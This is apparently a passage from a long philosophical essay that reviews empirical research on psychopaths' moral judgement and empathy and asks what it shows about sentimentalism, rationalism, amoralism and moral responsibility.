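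The researchers concluded, as their paper's title says, that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. The experiment doesn't support either claim very well. The dilemmas have no agreed answers, so a man may know right from wrong whether or not he would push. The similar answers show that psychopaths respond to the same features of a dilemma as other people do, but not that they know right from wrong. The researchers inferred that the psychopaths didn't care from their crimes, their diagnosis and a separate stress test, in which the stress hormone cortisol rose in the other two groups but not in the psychopaths. None of this measured whether the psychopaths cared about the people in the dilemmas.

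The finding of no difference is also weaker than it looks. With groups this small, a study can usually detect a difference only if it is about nine-tenths of a standard deviation or more, which psychologists class as a large effect. In eight of the eleven personal dilemmas where the harm would benefit other people, the psychopaths said yes more often than the comparison groups, and in four of those the gap was between 20 and 40 percentage points. These gaps could be due to chance, but fourteen men are too few to establish that.

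The scores reported for the fourteen men in the psychopathic group are also puzzling. The cut-off for the group was a PCL-R score of 26, and the paper gives their average as 27.08 with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average) of 8.61. If they had all scored between 26 and the maximum of 40, with an average so close to 26, the standard deviation could be at most about 4. Either the table contains a mistake or some of the men scored well below the cut-off.

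To check for lying, the researchers also asked how important it is to keep a promise or not to steal. The psychopaths scored about the same as the others. But a liar would also say it is very important not to steal, so this check is of little use.

Other studies of dilemmas have found a difference. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) summarises research by Koenigs and colleagues, who reported that psychopathic prisoners were more willing than other prisoners to accept impersonal harms. They also reported that psychopathic prisoners with little anxiety were more willing to accept personal harms. Bartels and Pizarro found a similar tendency among undergraduates who described themselves as having psychopathic traits.

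Some of the disagreement may come from the wording of the questions. A person can be asked what she would do or what it would be acceptable to do, and her answers can differ. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports in its title a difference in what people would do but not in what they judge acceptable. This fits the idea that psychopaths have ordinary moral opinions but give them less weight when they decide how to act. It fits less well with the Dutch study, which found no difference although the men were asked what they would do.

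*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on dilemmas, describes another experiment, which separated people's own standards from their knowledge of other people's. Researchers asked one group of American online workers whether they personally found an action acceptable, and another group whether society would. Psychopathic traits should be equally related to both kinds of answer if people with those traits only misunderstand what society considers wrong, but related only to the personal answers if they understand society's standards perfectly and don't share them. The results suggest that such people are slightly worse at judging what others think is wrong and also agree with it less.

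### Pooling the results

Marshall and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis, which estimates an average effect by combining the results of many studies. It covered 27 samples with 4,376 participants and included sacrificial dilemmas and tests of moral reasoning in the tradition of Kohlberg, but not the moral/conventional task. In the Kohlberg tests, participants judge which considerations matter most in deciding, for example, whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Someone who thinks first of avoiding prison scores lower than someone who appeals to the value of human life.

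The average correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was .14, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means that two things are unrelated. Suppose we split people into a more psychopathic half and a less psychopathic half. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 54 of every 100 people in the more psychopathic half would have more unusual moral judgement than the typical person, compared with 50 if there were no correlation. We can therefore predict almost nothing about how someone will judge a dilemma from their psychopathy score.

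A second, smaller analysis used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which people rate how much weight they give to different moral concerns. The table shows the main results.

| Measure | Correlation with psychopathy |
|---|---|
| Choosing to sacrifice one person for several | .16 |
| Less advanced reasoning on Kohlberg-type tests | .10 (not statistically significant) |
| Concern about harm | −.26 |
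| Concern about fairness | −.17 |
| Concern about purity | −.15 |
| Concern about respect for authority | −.14 |
| Concern about loyalty to one's group | −.07 (not statistically significant) |

The paper's abstract describes the result for moral reasoning as significant, but the results section gives a *p*-value of .11. If there were no real relationship, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this large about one time in nine.

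Even .14 may be too high. The published studies averaged .18 and the unpublished ones .03, as we would expect if researchers were less likely to publish studies that found no effect. But the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and other checks for this bias found no sign of it.

Calling these correlations evidence of a moral deficit also involves a judgement about ethics. Marshall and colleagues counted a willingness to sacrifice one person to save five as a sign of deficient moral judgement. Utilitarians think that choice is right, and Marshall and colleagues note the irony that psychopaths would be the more rational judges by some definitions.

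By the paper's figures, only 344 of the 4,376 participants, about 8 per cent, had a score on Hare's checklist or one of its variants. Most of the others were students or members of the public who filled in questionnaires about themselves. A student who reports being a bit callous is very different from Cleckley's patients. The analysis found no significant difference between types of sample, but with so few offenders it could easily have missed one.

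Because the average correlation is small, the studies that found no deficit may have had too few participants to detect one. If the true correlation is .14, a study of 109 people has only about a three in ten chance of detecting it. The forced-choice experiment makes a large deficit in telling moral from conventional wrongs unlikely, but it does not rule out a slight one.

### Harm, fear and accidents

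The largest correlation in the table, with concern about harm, is still modest. On the same assumptions as before, about 58 of every 100 people in the more psychopathic half would care less about harm than the typical person. The correlation appears in prisons as well as in online surveys. Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011), in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, gave the questionnaire to 222 male offenders. The more psychopathic men showed weaker support for preventing harm and for fairness, but not for respecting authority, loyalty or purity. This is roughly what we would expect if they cared less about other people's suffering but had nothing against rules as such. The pooled analysis fits this explanation less well, because more psychopathic people there also showed weaker support for purity and authority, and the correlation for harm was not significantly larger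 than the rest.

*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the standard tasks fail to detect the problem because they ask about the wrong kind of harm. A dilemma about a train tests abstract principles, and a person can work out an acceptable answer from what they know about death and numbers. To judge a story about someone who deliberately frightens another person, they have to appreciate why fear is bad. The researchers separated the two kinds of judgement in samples from the general public and report that psychopathic traits do affect moral judgement when the task is designed this way.

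In an anecdote often repeated in this research, a prison interviewer asked a psychopathic sex offender why he had no empathy for his victims. He said he could see they were frightened but did not really understand it, because he had been frightened himself and had not found it unpleasant. He seems to lack the kind of understanding that Véliz thinks a moral agent needs. But this is one man's remark, and he had reason to make excuses.

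Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic prisoners were more willing than other prisoners to call accidental harms permissible. In one example, a woman puts poison in a friend's coffee, believing it is sugar, and the friend dies. The researchers think that psychopaths fail to appreciate the victim's emotional experience, and so base their judgement on the woman's innocent intention. This is a real difference in judgement, but an odd example of a moral deficit, because many philosophers would say that the woman did nothing wrong and that people who condemn her are letting their horror at the death influence them.

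### Affective and cognitive empathy

*The anatomy of empathy*, a review of research on shared experience, calls psychopathy "perhaps the archetypal empathy disorder". Both parts of the usual view, that psychopaths lack affective empathy but have normal cognitive empathy, need qualifying.

The most important experiment on affective empathy is by Harma Meffert and colleagues, who published it in 2013. They scanned the brains of psychopathic offenders and of healthy men in three situations, which *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes:

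- The men watched a film of a hand being hurt, without any instructions.
- They watched again while trying to imagine what the person in the film was feeling.
- They had the same things done to their own hands.

In most people, seeing someone else in pain activates some of the same brain areas as being in pain. In one study, when psychopaths simply watched, this overlap was much weaker than in healthy men. When the researchers told the psychopaths to imagine the other person's feelings, the overlap was similar to that in the healthy men.

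This suggests that psychopaths can empathise but don't do so spontaneously. The psychopaths in the scanner were more like a man who could hear a baby crying if he listened, but is thinking about something else, than like a man who is deaf. If that is right, "lacks empathy" describes how psychopaths usually respond rather than what they are able to do.

The evidence for this is indirect. Overlapping brain activity is not the same as a shared feeling, and *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls the interpretation somewhat speculative because it depends entirely on brain responses. Trying to imagine a feeling might activate these areas without producing any concern. A torturer can vividly imagine his victim's pain and enjoy it. The experiment also does not show that the men would behave better if someone reminded them to empathise.

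Studies since the 1940s have also disagreed about whether antisocial people are poor at cognitive empathy, or working out what others think and feel. In 1996 Blair and colleagues gave psychopathic and other offenders simple stories about what people believe, and the psychopaths did as well as the others. That result fits the image of the cunning manipulator, but simple stories don't test whether someone notices that a joke has hurt a colleague. The Meffert experiment also makes the two kinds of empathy harder to separate, because the men used a cognitive effort, imagining a feeling on request, to produce what looks like an affective response.

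Brain scans have shown differences between psychopaths and other people even when their judgements are the same. Cima and colleagues describe research by Andrea Glenn and others, who gave the same kind of dilemmas to psychopaths living outside prison. Their answers were like everyone else's, but they had less activity in the amygdala, which is involved in fear and other negative emotions, and more in an area associated with deliberate reasoning. A natural interpretation is that they used reasoning to reach answers that other people reach partly by feeling, but this is uncertain because each of these areas is active in many tasks.

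### People who cannot tell what they feel

Alexithymia is difficulty identifying one's own emotions. Someone with alexithymia might notice a tight stomach and shaking hands without realising that he is anxious. This matters because many studies of psychopathy ask people to report what they feel. A man who says he feels no guilt may have none, or he may have a feeling he cannot recognise as guilt.

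Each possibility may apply to a different kind of psychopath. Researchers often distinguish *primary* psychopathy, marked by coldness and fearlessness, from *secondary* psychopathy, marked by impulsiveness and often anxiety or anger. *Effects of Primary and Secondary Psychopathy on Deontological and Utilitarian Response Tendencies* examined both in undergraduates. Students high in either kind were less inclined to reject harmful acts in dilemmas. For secondary psychopathy, alexithymia, or trouble identifying one's own emotions, mediated this link. Students high in secondary psychopathy had more of this trouble, and people with more of it were less concerned about avoiding harm.

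The participants were students answering questions about hypothetical cases, and a statistical link cannot show what causes what. But the link is a reason to be careful with the word "unfeeling". A machine with no emotions and a man who can't identify his emotions would give the same answers on a questionnaire, though only the machine would be judging without feeling.

### Whether psychopathy is one thing

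Some critics doubt that there is a moral deficit to explain. In 2020, Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths reviewed the research on people diagnosed with Hare's checklist and concluded that it did not support the common belief that such people have no conscience. Jalava and Griffiths had warned philosophers in 2017 against basing arguments on a few striking studies. Larsen's book *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025) extends the criticism to the diagnosis itself.

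The history of Blair's experiment supports their complaint. Philosophers spent years debating the implications of the claim that psychopaths cannot distinguish moral from conventional rules. The main evidence for it was the answers of a few men who may have been trying to please their doctors. In a larger study with a better method, psychopathy scores did not predict how well participants distinguished the two kinds of rules.

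Researchers who believe in a moral deficit have two main replies. One is that the tasks are at fault, for example because dilemmas about trains leave out fear and distress. This has some merit. People's views about trains have little effect on how they behave, and someone may give a sensible answer on paper that he would forget as soon as he was angry. But if researchers can always blame the test, no result can count against their theory, so they need to say in advance which task's results they would accept as evidence against it.

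The other reply is that "psychopathy" combines traits that have different effects. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that the four facets of the PCL-R had contrasting relationships with choices in dilemmas. If coldness made a man more willing to sacrifice one person for five and impulsiveness made him less willing, two men with the same total score could give opposite answers, and a study that used only the total would find no effect. The paper points out that such contrasting relationships could explain why earlier studies contradicted each other.

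This explanation is good, but it supports part of the critics' case. If the facets of psychopathy relate to moral judgement in opposite ways, the total score is a poor guide to anyone's moral psychology, and it is unclear whom claims about what "psychopaths judge" describe. Researchers can reasonably keep studying coldness, impulsiveness and dishonesty, and may also find that these traits often occur together. That would justify using "psychopathy" as a convenient label, but it would not show that there is a single condition, with a single deficit, for philosophers to reason about.

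### How close real psychopaths come to the philosophers' version

There is good evidence that psychopaths know the rules, in the sense that they can tell which acts other people consider wrong. Experiments have found at most small differences between psychopaths and others in this ability. The evidence is much thinner on whether psychopaths understand why the rules matter. The psychopaths Blair studied seldom mentioned victims, and offenders with higher psychopathy scores gave less weight to preventing harm. *Moral identity in psychopathy* (2010), a large online survey, found that people with more psychopathic traits cared less about being moral people. The people in these studies may not have understood why the rules matter, or they may have understood but not cared much.

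The claim that psychopaths feel nothing is mostly false. They get angry and bored, they feel pain, and under instruction their brains respond to another person's pain much as other people's do. The narrower claim that they feel little guilt or compassion is still plausible, but the studies provide less independent support for it than they appear to, because researchers use lack of remorse and lack of empathy as criteria when deciding who is a psychopath. A group chosen partly for having no remorse will have less of it than other people. Only separate measures, such as the cortisol test and the brain scans, can provide further evidence.

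No experiment has yet found a group of people with full moral knowledge and no moral emotion. Such individuals may exist, since a few extreme cases may not show up in a group average, and published descriptions of patients such as Frank suggest what they might be like. To find them, researchers would need to select people for a near-total absence of guilt and compassion, regardless of criminal record, and then test whether they can explain why an act is wrong in unfamiliar cases. Until someone does this, philosophers can use such a psychopath in thought experiments but should not present his existence as an established fact.

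## Whether psychopaths show that morality depends on emotion

Sentimentalists hold that morality rests on feeling. Their classic source is David Hume, who thought that only sympathy could be its foundation. Rationalists hold that morality rests on reason, a view classically traced to Immanuel Kant. He derived duties from the principle that you should act only on a rule you could will everyone to follow, which he thought every rational being must accept. Since about 2000, both sides have cited psychopaths as evidence.

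### The sentimentalist argument

*Introduction to the Emotional Grammar of Psychopaths* (Tovar-Bohórquez, 2026) summarises two influential versions of sentimentalism. According to Shaun Nichols, moral judgement combines rules people learn from their society with innate emotional responses. Such a response supports the rule against hitting, but not the rule about which side of the plate the fork goes on. Jesse Prinz goes further and holds that moral judgements consist of emotional dispositions, so someone who thinks stealing is wrong is disposed to feel guilty if she steals and indignant if somebody else does. On Nichols's account, a psychopath has the rules but lacks the feeling that gives them force, while on Prinz's he makes no genuine moral judgements.

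The argument from psychopathy that they share runs roughly as follows:

1. Psychopaths reason as well as other people do.
2. They lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion.
3. They fail at morality.
4. The best explanation of their failure is that they lack moral emotions.
5. Morality therefore depends on emotion.

The third step is ambiguous, because there are several ways to fail at morality. Tieu (2012), in *Moral Competence and the Psychopath*, borrows from cognitive science the distinction between competence, what someone can do, and performance, what they actually do. For example, a drunk man may garble his sentences even though he still knows English. Psychopaths' moral judgements differ little from other people's, so they seem to fail mainly in performance. Nichols can accept this, since he thinks that psychopaths know the rules but lack the motive to follow them. Prinz has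 more to explain, because on his view people with so little guilt and indignation should not give mostly normal answers. He can reply that they are only reporting what other people think.

The evidence for the second step is mixed. Heidi Maibom reviews it in *Psychopathy* (2018), a journal issue edited by Marko Jurjako, Luca Malatesti and John McMillan. She found at least four studies in which psychopaths reported normal levels of concern for others on a standard questionnaire, though they may have been lying or may not have understood what empathy is. On measures that are harder to fake, such as sweating and startle reflexes, psychopaths usually respond more weakly to other people's distress. But these measure stress or fear rather than compassion, and a nurse who stays calm while a patient screams may still care about him a great deal.

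Recordings of the brain's electrical activity suggest that psychopaths notice suffering and then lose interest in it. In one study, their first response to other people's pain was normal, but a later response, which reflects continued attention, was weak. Maibom compares this to the way people who love their dogs avoid thinking about factory farms. Perhaps psychopaths often choose not to empathise, as most of us do when it would be inconvenient. This comparison doesn't fit every case, since most people don't ignore their own mother's suffering. Bollard cites one of Cleckley's patients, a 17-year-old called Pete, who refused to fetch some shopping for his mother when she was ill and visibly in pain.

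In *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, Finlay (2011) criticises a related argument by David Shoemaker, who infers from psychopaths' emotional deficit that they are insensitive to moral reasons. Finlay thinks that "emotional deficit" and "insensitivity to moral reasons" are both ambiguous, and that once we settle what they mean, the argument either equivocates or conflicts with the evidence. The sentimentalist argument has a similar problem. Its second step is probably false of most psychopaths if it means that they have no moral emotions. If it means that they have weak ones, it is plausible, but it supports only the conclusion that people with weaker moral emotions behave worse.

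The fourth step also has a problem. Secondary psychopaths pay close attention to emotional faces and may not score high on lack of empathy, yet Maibom cites evidence that they are more violent than the colder primary psychopaths. So a lack of feeling can't fully explain psychopathic violence. It may still explain the kind Blair considered typical of psychopaths, which is planned and aimed at getting something, such as hurting a man to make him hand over his money.

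### Kennett's comparison with autistic people

In *Autism, empathy and moral agency* (2002), Jeanette Kennett tests the fourth step by comparing psychopaths with autistic people. If a lack of empathy made psychopaths amoral, it should make other people amoral too. Clinicians also attributed a lack of empathy to autistic people, but many autistic people are plainly conscientious. Kennett concludes that psychopaths must be missing something else.

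She limited her argument to people whom clinicians called "high-functioning". Many autistic people reject that label. As Hens and colleagues (2019) explain, it does not always convey how well someone functions or how severe their daily challenges are.

Bollard discusses two of Kennett's examples. Temple Grandin, an autistic animal scientist, described building a mental library of "videotapes" of how people behave, which she replays to work out what someone in a similar situation is likely to do. The autistic activist Jim Sinclair described meeting a person who was sobbing with grief. Sinclair could tell that the person was upset and that something would help, but did not know at first that it was touch.

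Kennett thinks that Sinclair treated the person's distress as a reason to act and then tried to find out the right thing to do. She calls this concern "reverence for reason", which is Kant's idea of doing one's duty for its own sake. She considers it the core moral motive and thinks someone can have it without being good at empathy.

Kennett thinks that psychopaths are not guided by reasons because they do not properly understand what it is to have an end, or what reasons an end creates. Hare describes a psychopath who wanted to buy beer for a party but had forgotten his wallet. He bludgeoned the shopkeeper rather than go without the beer or fetch the money. He gave no weight to the shopkeeper's interests, and hardly any to his own interest in staying out of prison. On Kennett's account, both are failures to be guided by reasons, so the case of psychopathy supports Kant rather than Hume.

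### What the comparison leaves out

The comparison between psychopaths and autistic people works only if both groups lack the same kind of empathy. Elisa Aaltola's *Affective empathy as core moral agency* (2014) examines the view that moral agency requires affective empathy in particular. If autistic people have trouble mainly with cognitive empathy, they are not a counterexample to this view.

Bollard makes the same objection and describes two experiments that support it. In one, parents playing with their children pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. The autistic children were less likely than the others to notice, but those who did notice reacted emotionally and offered comfort as often as the other children did. In the other, autistic people had trouble telling from photographs what someone was feeling, but once the researchers told them, their emotional reactions were about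 as strong as everyone else's. Psychopaths seem to have the opposite pattern, since they can often read feelings but respond to them weakly. Dana Nelkin's *Fine Cuts of Moral Agency* also argues that we can explain why many autistic people could have a moral understanding that psychopaths lack.

Bollard also thinks Kennett reads too much into her examples. Grandin may have built her library to do right by people, or only to make them less bewildering. Sinclair could have had any of three motives: to do what was morally right, whatever it was; to fit in by doing what people normally do; or to comfort someone who was crying. Sinclair's description is compatible with all three, but only the first is reverence for reason.

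The first may not be the best motive, either. Field (2021), in *Moral Appraisal for Everyone*, quotes Michael Smith, a leading rationalist, who thinks that good people care directly about things like honesty and their friends' welfare, and not only about doing whatever is right. Most of us would rather have a friend who comforts us because we are sad than one who does it because it is the correct thing to do. The example gives Kennett's argument less support if Sinclair acted from that sort of concern, though it then reflects better on Sinclair.

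Kant may not have been as hostile to feeling as this dispute implies. He thought we have an indirect duty to cultivate compassion, and so should visit sickrooms and debtors' prisons instead of avoiding them. Bollard infers that affective empathy can help a Kantian agent notice when someone needs help. Dineen (2018), in *Kant, emotion and autism*, also rejects the picture of Kant's moral agent as coldly rational. But affective empathy isn't essential for this purpose if we can notice the need in another way, as Grandin tries to do with her library.

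Claims about what autistic people lack need more care than either side took. Autism varies widely, and a finding about one group of children does not describe everyone with the diagnosis. In 2010, Geoffrey Bird and colleagues reported that weaker brain responses to another person's pain were associated not with autism itself but with alexithymia, which some autistic and some non-autistic people have. Non-autistic people also often misread autistic people. The sociologist Damian Milton called this mutual difficulty the "double empathy problem" in 2012. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) applies this to the philosophers' argument. If difficulty with empathy reduces a person's moral agency, then non-autistic people have reduced agency when they deal with autistic people.

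Kennett's comparison still shows that people who find it hard to read others can care about them and treat them well. This is a good reason to deny that moral agency requires much cognitive empathy, but it doesn't refute Aaltola. For that, Kennett would need examples of people who have very little affective empathy but are reliably conscientious. A study of autistic and non-autistic people with severe alexithymia might find some, though someone who cannot identify his compassion may still feel it.

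### Whether psychopaths reason normally

Rationalists can also dispute the first step of the sentimentalist argument. In *Moral unreason*, Maibom (2005) argues that psychopaths have impaired practical reason, the reasoning people use to decide what to do. If so, rationalists can explain psychopaths' moral failings at least as well as sentimentalists can.

According to Maibom's later review, psychopaths tend to miss information outside their focus and find it hard to shift their attention. They feel pain and disappointment, but punishment deters them less than it does other people while they are pursuing a goal. They are slow to stop an action they have learned brings a reward when it begins to bring punishment instead. She suggests that a person fixed on a goal may lose sight of other people's welfare, much as a driver looking for a parking space may fail to see a cyclist.

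In *Responsibility status of the psychopath*, Paul Litton similarly argues that psychopaths have defects in rational self-governance, the general capacity to direct one's life by reasons, as well as in their moral capacities. The usual description is that they can reason practically but cannot grasp moral considerations or control themselves in light of them. The man with the beer fits Litton's description better.

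These defects are real, but they don't explain enough. An attention problem might explain why a man running for a bus knocks over an old woman, but not why he feels no regret that evening, when he has nothing else to attend to. People with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder are often distractible and impulsive, yet many are very sorry when they hurt someone. The comparison isn't exact, because their attention problems differ from those of psychopaths, but it is the same kind of test that Kennett applied to empathy. Bad planning also would not explain any callousness in "successful" psychopaths, since Jurjako and colleagues note that researchers credit them with better than average reasoning and self-control.

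*On Rational Amoralists* presents a dilemma for rationalists who claim that amoral people are irrational. If "irrational" means bad at choosing means to one's ends, the claim conflicts with the evidence. If it means something more than that, the claim faces conceptual problems. For example, a rationalist could define anyone who ignores other people's interests as irrational, but then psychopaths would provide no evidence for the theory.

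Rationalism can survive all this if it is a theory about what justifies moral requirements rather than about how people come to obey them. Gamblers often believe that a number is due because it hasn't come up lately, and their mistake doesn't count against probability theory. Similarly, a psychopath's indifference to a reason doesn't show that it isn't a reason. Kennett (2006) concludes in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?* that rationalist accounts of moral judgement are perfectly compatible with the evidence cited against them. But rationalists who rely on this defence can't also cite psychopaths as evidence for their view.

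### Elliot and ordinary decisions

The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient called Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Elliot had been a good husband and a successful businessman until he developed a brain tumour. Surgeons removed it, along with damaged tissue from his frontal lobes. He still scored well on tests of intelligence and memory, and on a test of moral reasoning in Kohlberg's tradition.

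But he could no longer run his life. At work he might spend an afternoon deciding whether to sort documents by date, size or relevance. He lost his job, put his savings into a venture with a disreputable partner, went bankrupt and got divorced. He told Damasio all this calmly. When Damasio showed him pictures of burning houses and injured people, he said that subjects that used to move him no longer did.

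Damasio argued that emotions help people choose. Through experience, we come to associate certain options with bodily feelings, which he called *somatic markers*. A bad feeling about a potential business partner leads us to reject him before we have finished weighing his merits. Without such feelings, Elliot could list options indefinitely, but none stood out.

If Damasio is right, emotion serves decisions that have nothing to do with morality, such as how to file papers. Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, uses this to defend rationalism. He accepts evidence that psychopaths' bad behaviour comes from a deficit of feeling, but argues that feelings are part of how people respond to rational norms in general. This is a better defence than claiming that psychopaths are simply poor reasoners, because it doesn't depend on finding a large enough fault in their planning. It also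 means conceding most of what sentimentalists say about human psychology. The remaining dispute is whether feelings create moral reasons or only help people respond to them, which evidence from brain damage cannot settle.

Elliot is one man, and his injury may have affected more than his emotions. Critics have also questioned whether bodily signals guide decisions in the way Damasio proposed. Still, Elliot was foolish and unreliable after his injury, but he did not become cruel or predatory like a psychopath. Losing much of one's capacity for emotion as an adult evidently does not turn a decent person into a psychopath.

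### The amoralist

Suppose a financial adviser steals a retired couple's savings. He says the theft is wrong and can explain why, but he feels no reluctance. If he is sincere, he is an amoralist, someone who judges an act wrong but is wholly unmoved by that judgement. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person is possible.

*Internalists* think that moral judgement and motivation are necessarily connected. In Michael Smith's version, anyone who genuinely judges an act wrong has some motivation to avoid it, if they are rational. This condition allows for a severely depressed woman who judges that she should visit a sick friend but has no inclination to go. An internalist will therefore say that the adviser either is irrational or doesn't really judge his theft to be wrong. He may be using "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean "what other people call wrong".

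*Externalists* such as Adina Roskies argue that moral judgements usually come with motivation, but that people can make them without any corresponding motivation. On her view, the adviser believes the same thing about theft as his victims, but lacks a desire that most people have.

The internalist and the externalist can agree on everything the adviser says, does and feels. The internalist infers from his indifference that he has not made the judgement, while the externalist accepts his claim that he has and infers that someone can make the judgement and still be indifferent. Another psychopath who says the right things but acts wrongly won't settle the dispute, because each side already has an explanation for him.

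It might help to know whether the adviser ever thinks that everyone else is mistaken about what is wrong. If he does, he cannot be using "wrong" to mean "what other people call wrong". Applying moral rules to new cases is weaker evidence, because an anthropologist can do that with a community's taboos without accepting any of them. Roskies's main examples are people with brain damage like Elliot's, who support her case better than psychopaths do. They learned moral language while their emotions were normal, and it is hard to believe that an injury has made them forget what "wrong" means. Tieu adds that if moral judgement had to be part of governing one's life over time, young children and people with amnesia would make no moral judgements, although young children can tell moral rules from conventional ones.

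Real psychopaths are not very good examples of amoralists. An internalist like Smith requires only some motivation, which stronger desires can outweigh. A robber might feel a slight reluctance that disappears at the sight of an open till. Maibom stresses that the evidence shows psychopaths' abilities are weaker than other people's, not absent, and an internalist can accept that someone is only slightly moved.

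Tovar-Bohórquez thinks that psychopaths' real moral views show in how they typically behave rather than in what they say, because their proper-sounding judgements are often strategic. On this view, they have an alternative moral outlook instead of a defective one. This explains why they can sound moral and still act badly, but it treats behaviour as a more reliable guide to moral belief than it is. A man who keeps cheating on his wife may sincerely think it wrong and despise himself for it, and a swindler who always picks lonely victims need not think that he ought to.

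Rationalists often combine the conceptual claim that a moral requirement is, by definition, a requirement of reason with the substantive claim that such requirements exist. A fully rational amoralist would threaten the substantive claim, and a philosopher who gave it up but kept the conceptual claim would have to conclude that nothing is morally required. Chris Zarpentine suggests that we should then be prepared to give up the conceptual claim as well, and so keep morality without rationalism. It is a separate question whether any psychopaths are rational amoralists, and many are doubtful candidates because of their trouble with attention and punishment.

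### Three claims about emotion

The conclusion that morality depends on emotion can mean at least three things:

- Emotion helps human beings to learn morality.
- Human beings need emotion in order to act morally.
- Any moral agent whatsoever needs emotion.

The first claim has the best evidence. Blair proposed in the 1990s that people have a mechanism that inhibits violence when they see signs of distress, such as a frightened face. A child who hits her brother and sees him cry feels bad, and in time the thought of hitting makes her feel bad too. A child without this response would have to learn the rule against hitting the way she learns not to talk in class. Blair later revised his theory because psychopaths turned out to have serious problems making decisions too, but he still puts their weak response to others' suffering at the centre of the disorder.

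Cases of early brain damage provide some further support. In 1999, Steven Anderson, Damasio and colleagues described two young adults who had injured the front of their brains before they were sixteen months old. Unlike Elliot, both showed little guilt and reasoned poorly about moral questions. The contrast suggests that emotion matters more for acquiring moral knowledge than for keeping it. But two patients are very few, and such early injuries could have disrupted many kinds of learning.

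Psychopaths and Elliot are relevant to the second claim, but they support a weaker one, that people with less emotion are less likely to act well. A person can act well without feeling anything at the time, as in Semler's example, but nobody has found a human being who has never cared about anyone and still acts for moral reasons. Such a person would be hard to recognise, since someone who keeps his promises might do so only to avoid trouble.

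The third claim doesn't follow from the other two. A human pilot needs good eyesight to land an aeroplane, but an automatic landing system can follow a radio signal. Facts about what humans need cannot by themselves establish what every possible moral agent needs. To support the third claim, a sentimentalist has to argue that moral judgement or understanding consists partly of feeling, as Prinz, Rodogno and Véliz do in different ways. If Prinz is right, a being with no emotional dispositions makes no moral judgements, whether it was born or built. But psychopaths lend his argument little support, because his opponents can agree that psychopaths feel too little and still hold that they make genuine moral judgements.

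## Whether psychopaths can be held responsible, and in what sense

Even if psychopaths make genuine moral judgements, they may not be answerable for what they do. *Psychopaths and blame* cites Hare's case of a psychopath who conned and robbed vulnerable elderly women, then concluded that they "got their money's worth" from his attentions. Suppose one of these women lost the savings she lived on, as he knew she would, and now resents him.

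Philosophers disagree about whether resentment toward a psychopath is justified, largely because they disagree about what blame is. Some see blame as a demand, which is fair only if the person blamed can understand it. Others see it as a response to the attitude an act expresses, and think that attitude can deserve blame even if the person was incapable of a better one.

### Blame as a demand

In a 1962 essay, P. F. Strawson tied responsibility to reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude and guilt. Ramirez explains that these attitudes respond to the quality of a person's will, meaning what his act shows about how he regards other people. You resent a man who steps on your toes out of malice, but not one who does it to kill a poisonous spider about to bite you.

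The spider gives the man an *excuse*, because it shows you were wrong about his will on this occasion. An *exemption* makes resentment towards someone inappropriate in general. Ramirez's example is a woman with lasting delusions who knocks someone over because she thinks he is an alien. Strawson said we take an objective attitude towards such people, the same attitude Wolf thought fitting for a programmed android.

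A psychopathic swindler has no excuse if he knew what he was taking and nobody forced him to take it. But followers of Strawson think he may be exempt from responsibility. According to Jay Wallace, to hold someone responsible is to hold him to a demand, which is fair only if he can grasp the reasons behind the demand and control his conduct in light of them. Wallace thinks psychopathy disables this ability.

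John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza reach a similar conclusion through reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and adjust one's conduct to them. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, calls the two parts of this capacity receptivity and reactivity. A man with a phobia of lifts may be receptive without being reactive, because he sees every reason to take the lift to the fortieth floor but can't make himself get in. The swindler has both abilities in most matters, and would presumably drop his scheme if a detective moved in next door. But Fischer and Ravizza argue that some psychopaths cannot recognise *moral* reasons, so the prospect of ruining a woman could not stop them.

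They are wise to say this only of certain psychopaths, because studies suggest that most psychopaths' moral abilities are weaker than other people's but not absent. If the swindler has a weak grasp of moral reasons, Wallace's principle supports blaming him less, but not exempting him altogether.

Other philosophers reach the same verdict in different ways. Baxter's *Moral Responsibility and the Psychopath* lists arguments that psychopaths lack moral understanding, moral rationality, personhood or the capacity for full reactive attitudes. Ramirez says that on views like Wallace's, holding a psychopath accountable would be like resenting a foul-mouthed parrot. But unlike a parrot, which has no idea what it is saying, the swindler knew that the woman would be left with nothing.

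### Levy's argument from what psychopaths intend

In 2007, Neil Levy argued that psychopaths are not responsible because they cannot tell moral rules from conventional ones. The evidence for that claim now looks weak, and critics have attacked the distinction itself. Shoemaker (2011), in *Psychopathy, Responsibility, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, argues that it cannot support the conclusions theorists have drawn from it. An essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies adds that someone who regards a rule as a mere convention may still deserve blame for breaking it, if he knows that everyone else considers it moral and they are right.

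Levy now accepts that the distinction is not a test of morality as such, because its features don't always go together. For example, moral wrongs are supposed to be more serious than conventional ones, but pinching someone is less serious than blocking a motorway entrance at rush hour.

His newer argument in *Psychopaths and blame* (2014) concerns what he calls the moral content of an action. This depends on what the agent intends and on which considerations he is aware of. Following Nomy Arpaly, Levy distinguishes three grades:

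- An action has the most moral content if the agent responds to moral reasons.
- It has less if he is aware of moral reasons and disregards them.
- It has least if moral reasons don't register with him at all, even as something to ignore.

An ordinary swindler who robs an old woman knows that her distress is a moral reason to stop. A psychopathic swindler may know that she will be distressed, and may even deliberately ignore her distress, but Levy holds that he does not recognize it as a moral reason. On this view, his action therefore has a lower grade of moral content, and he deserves less blame.

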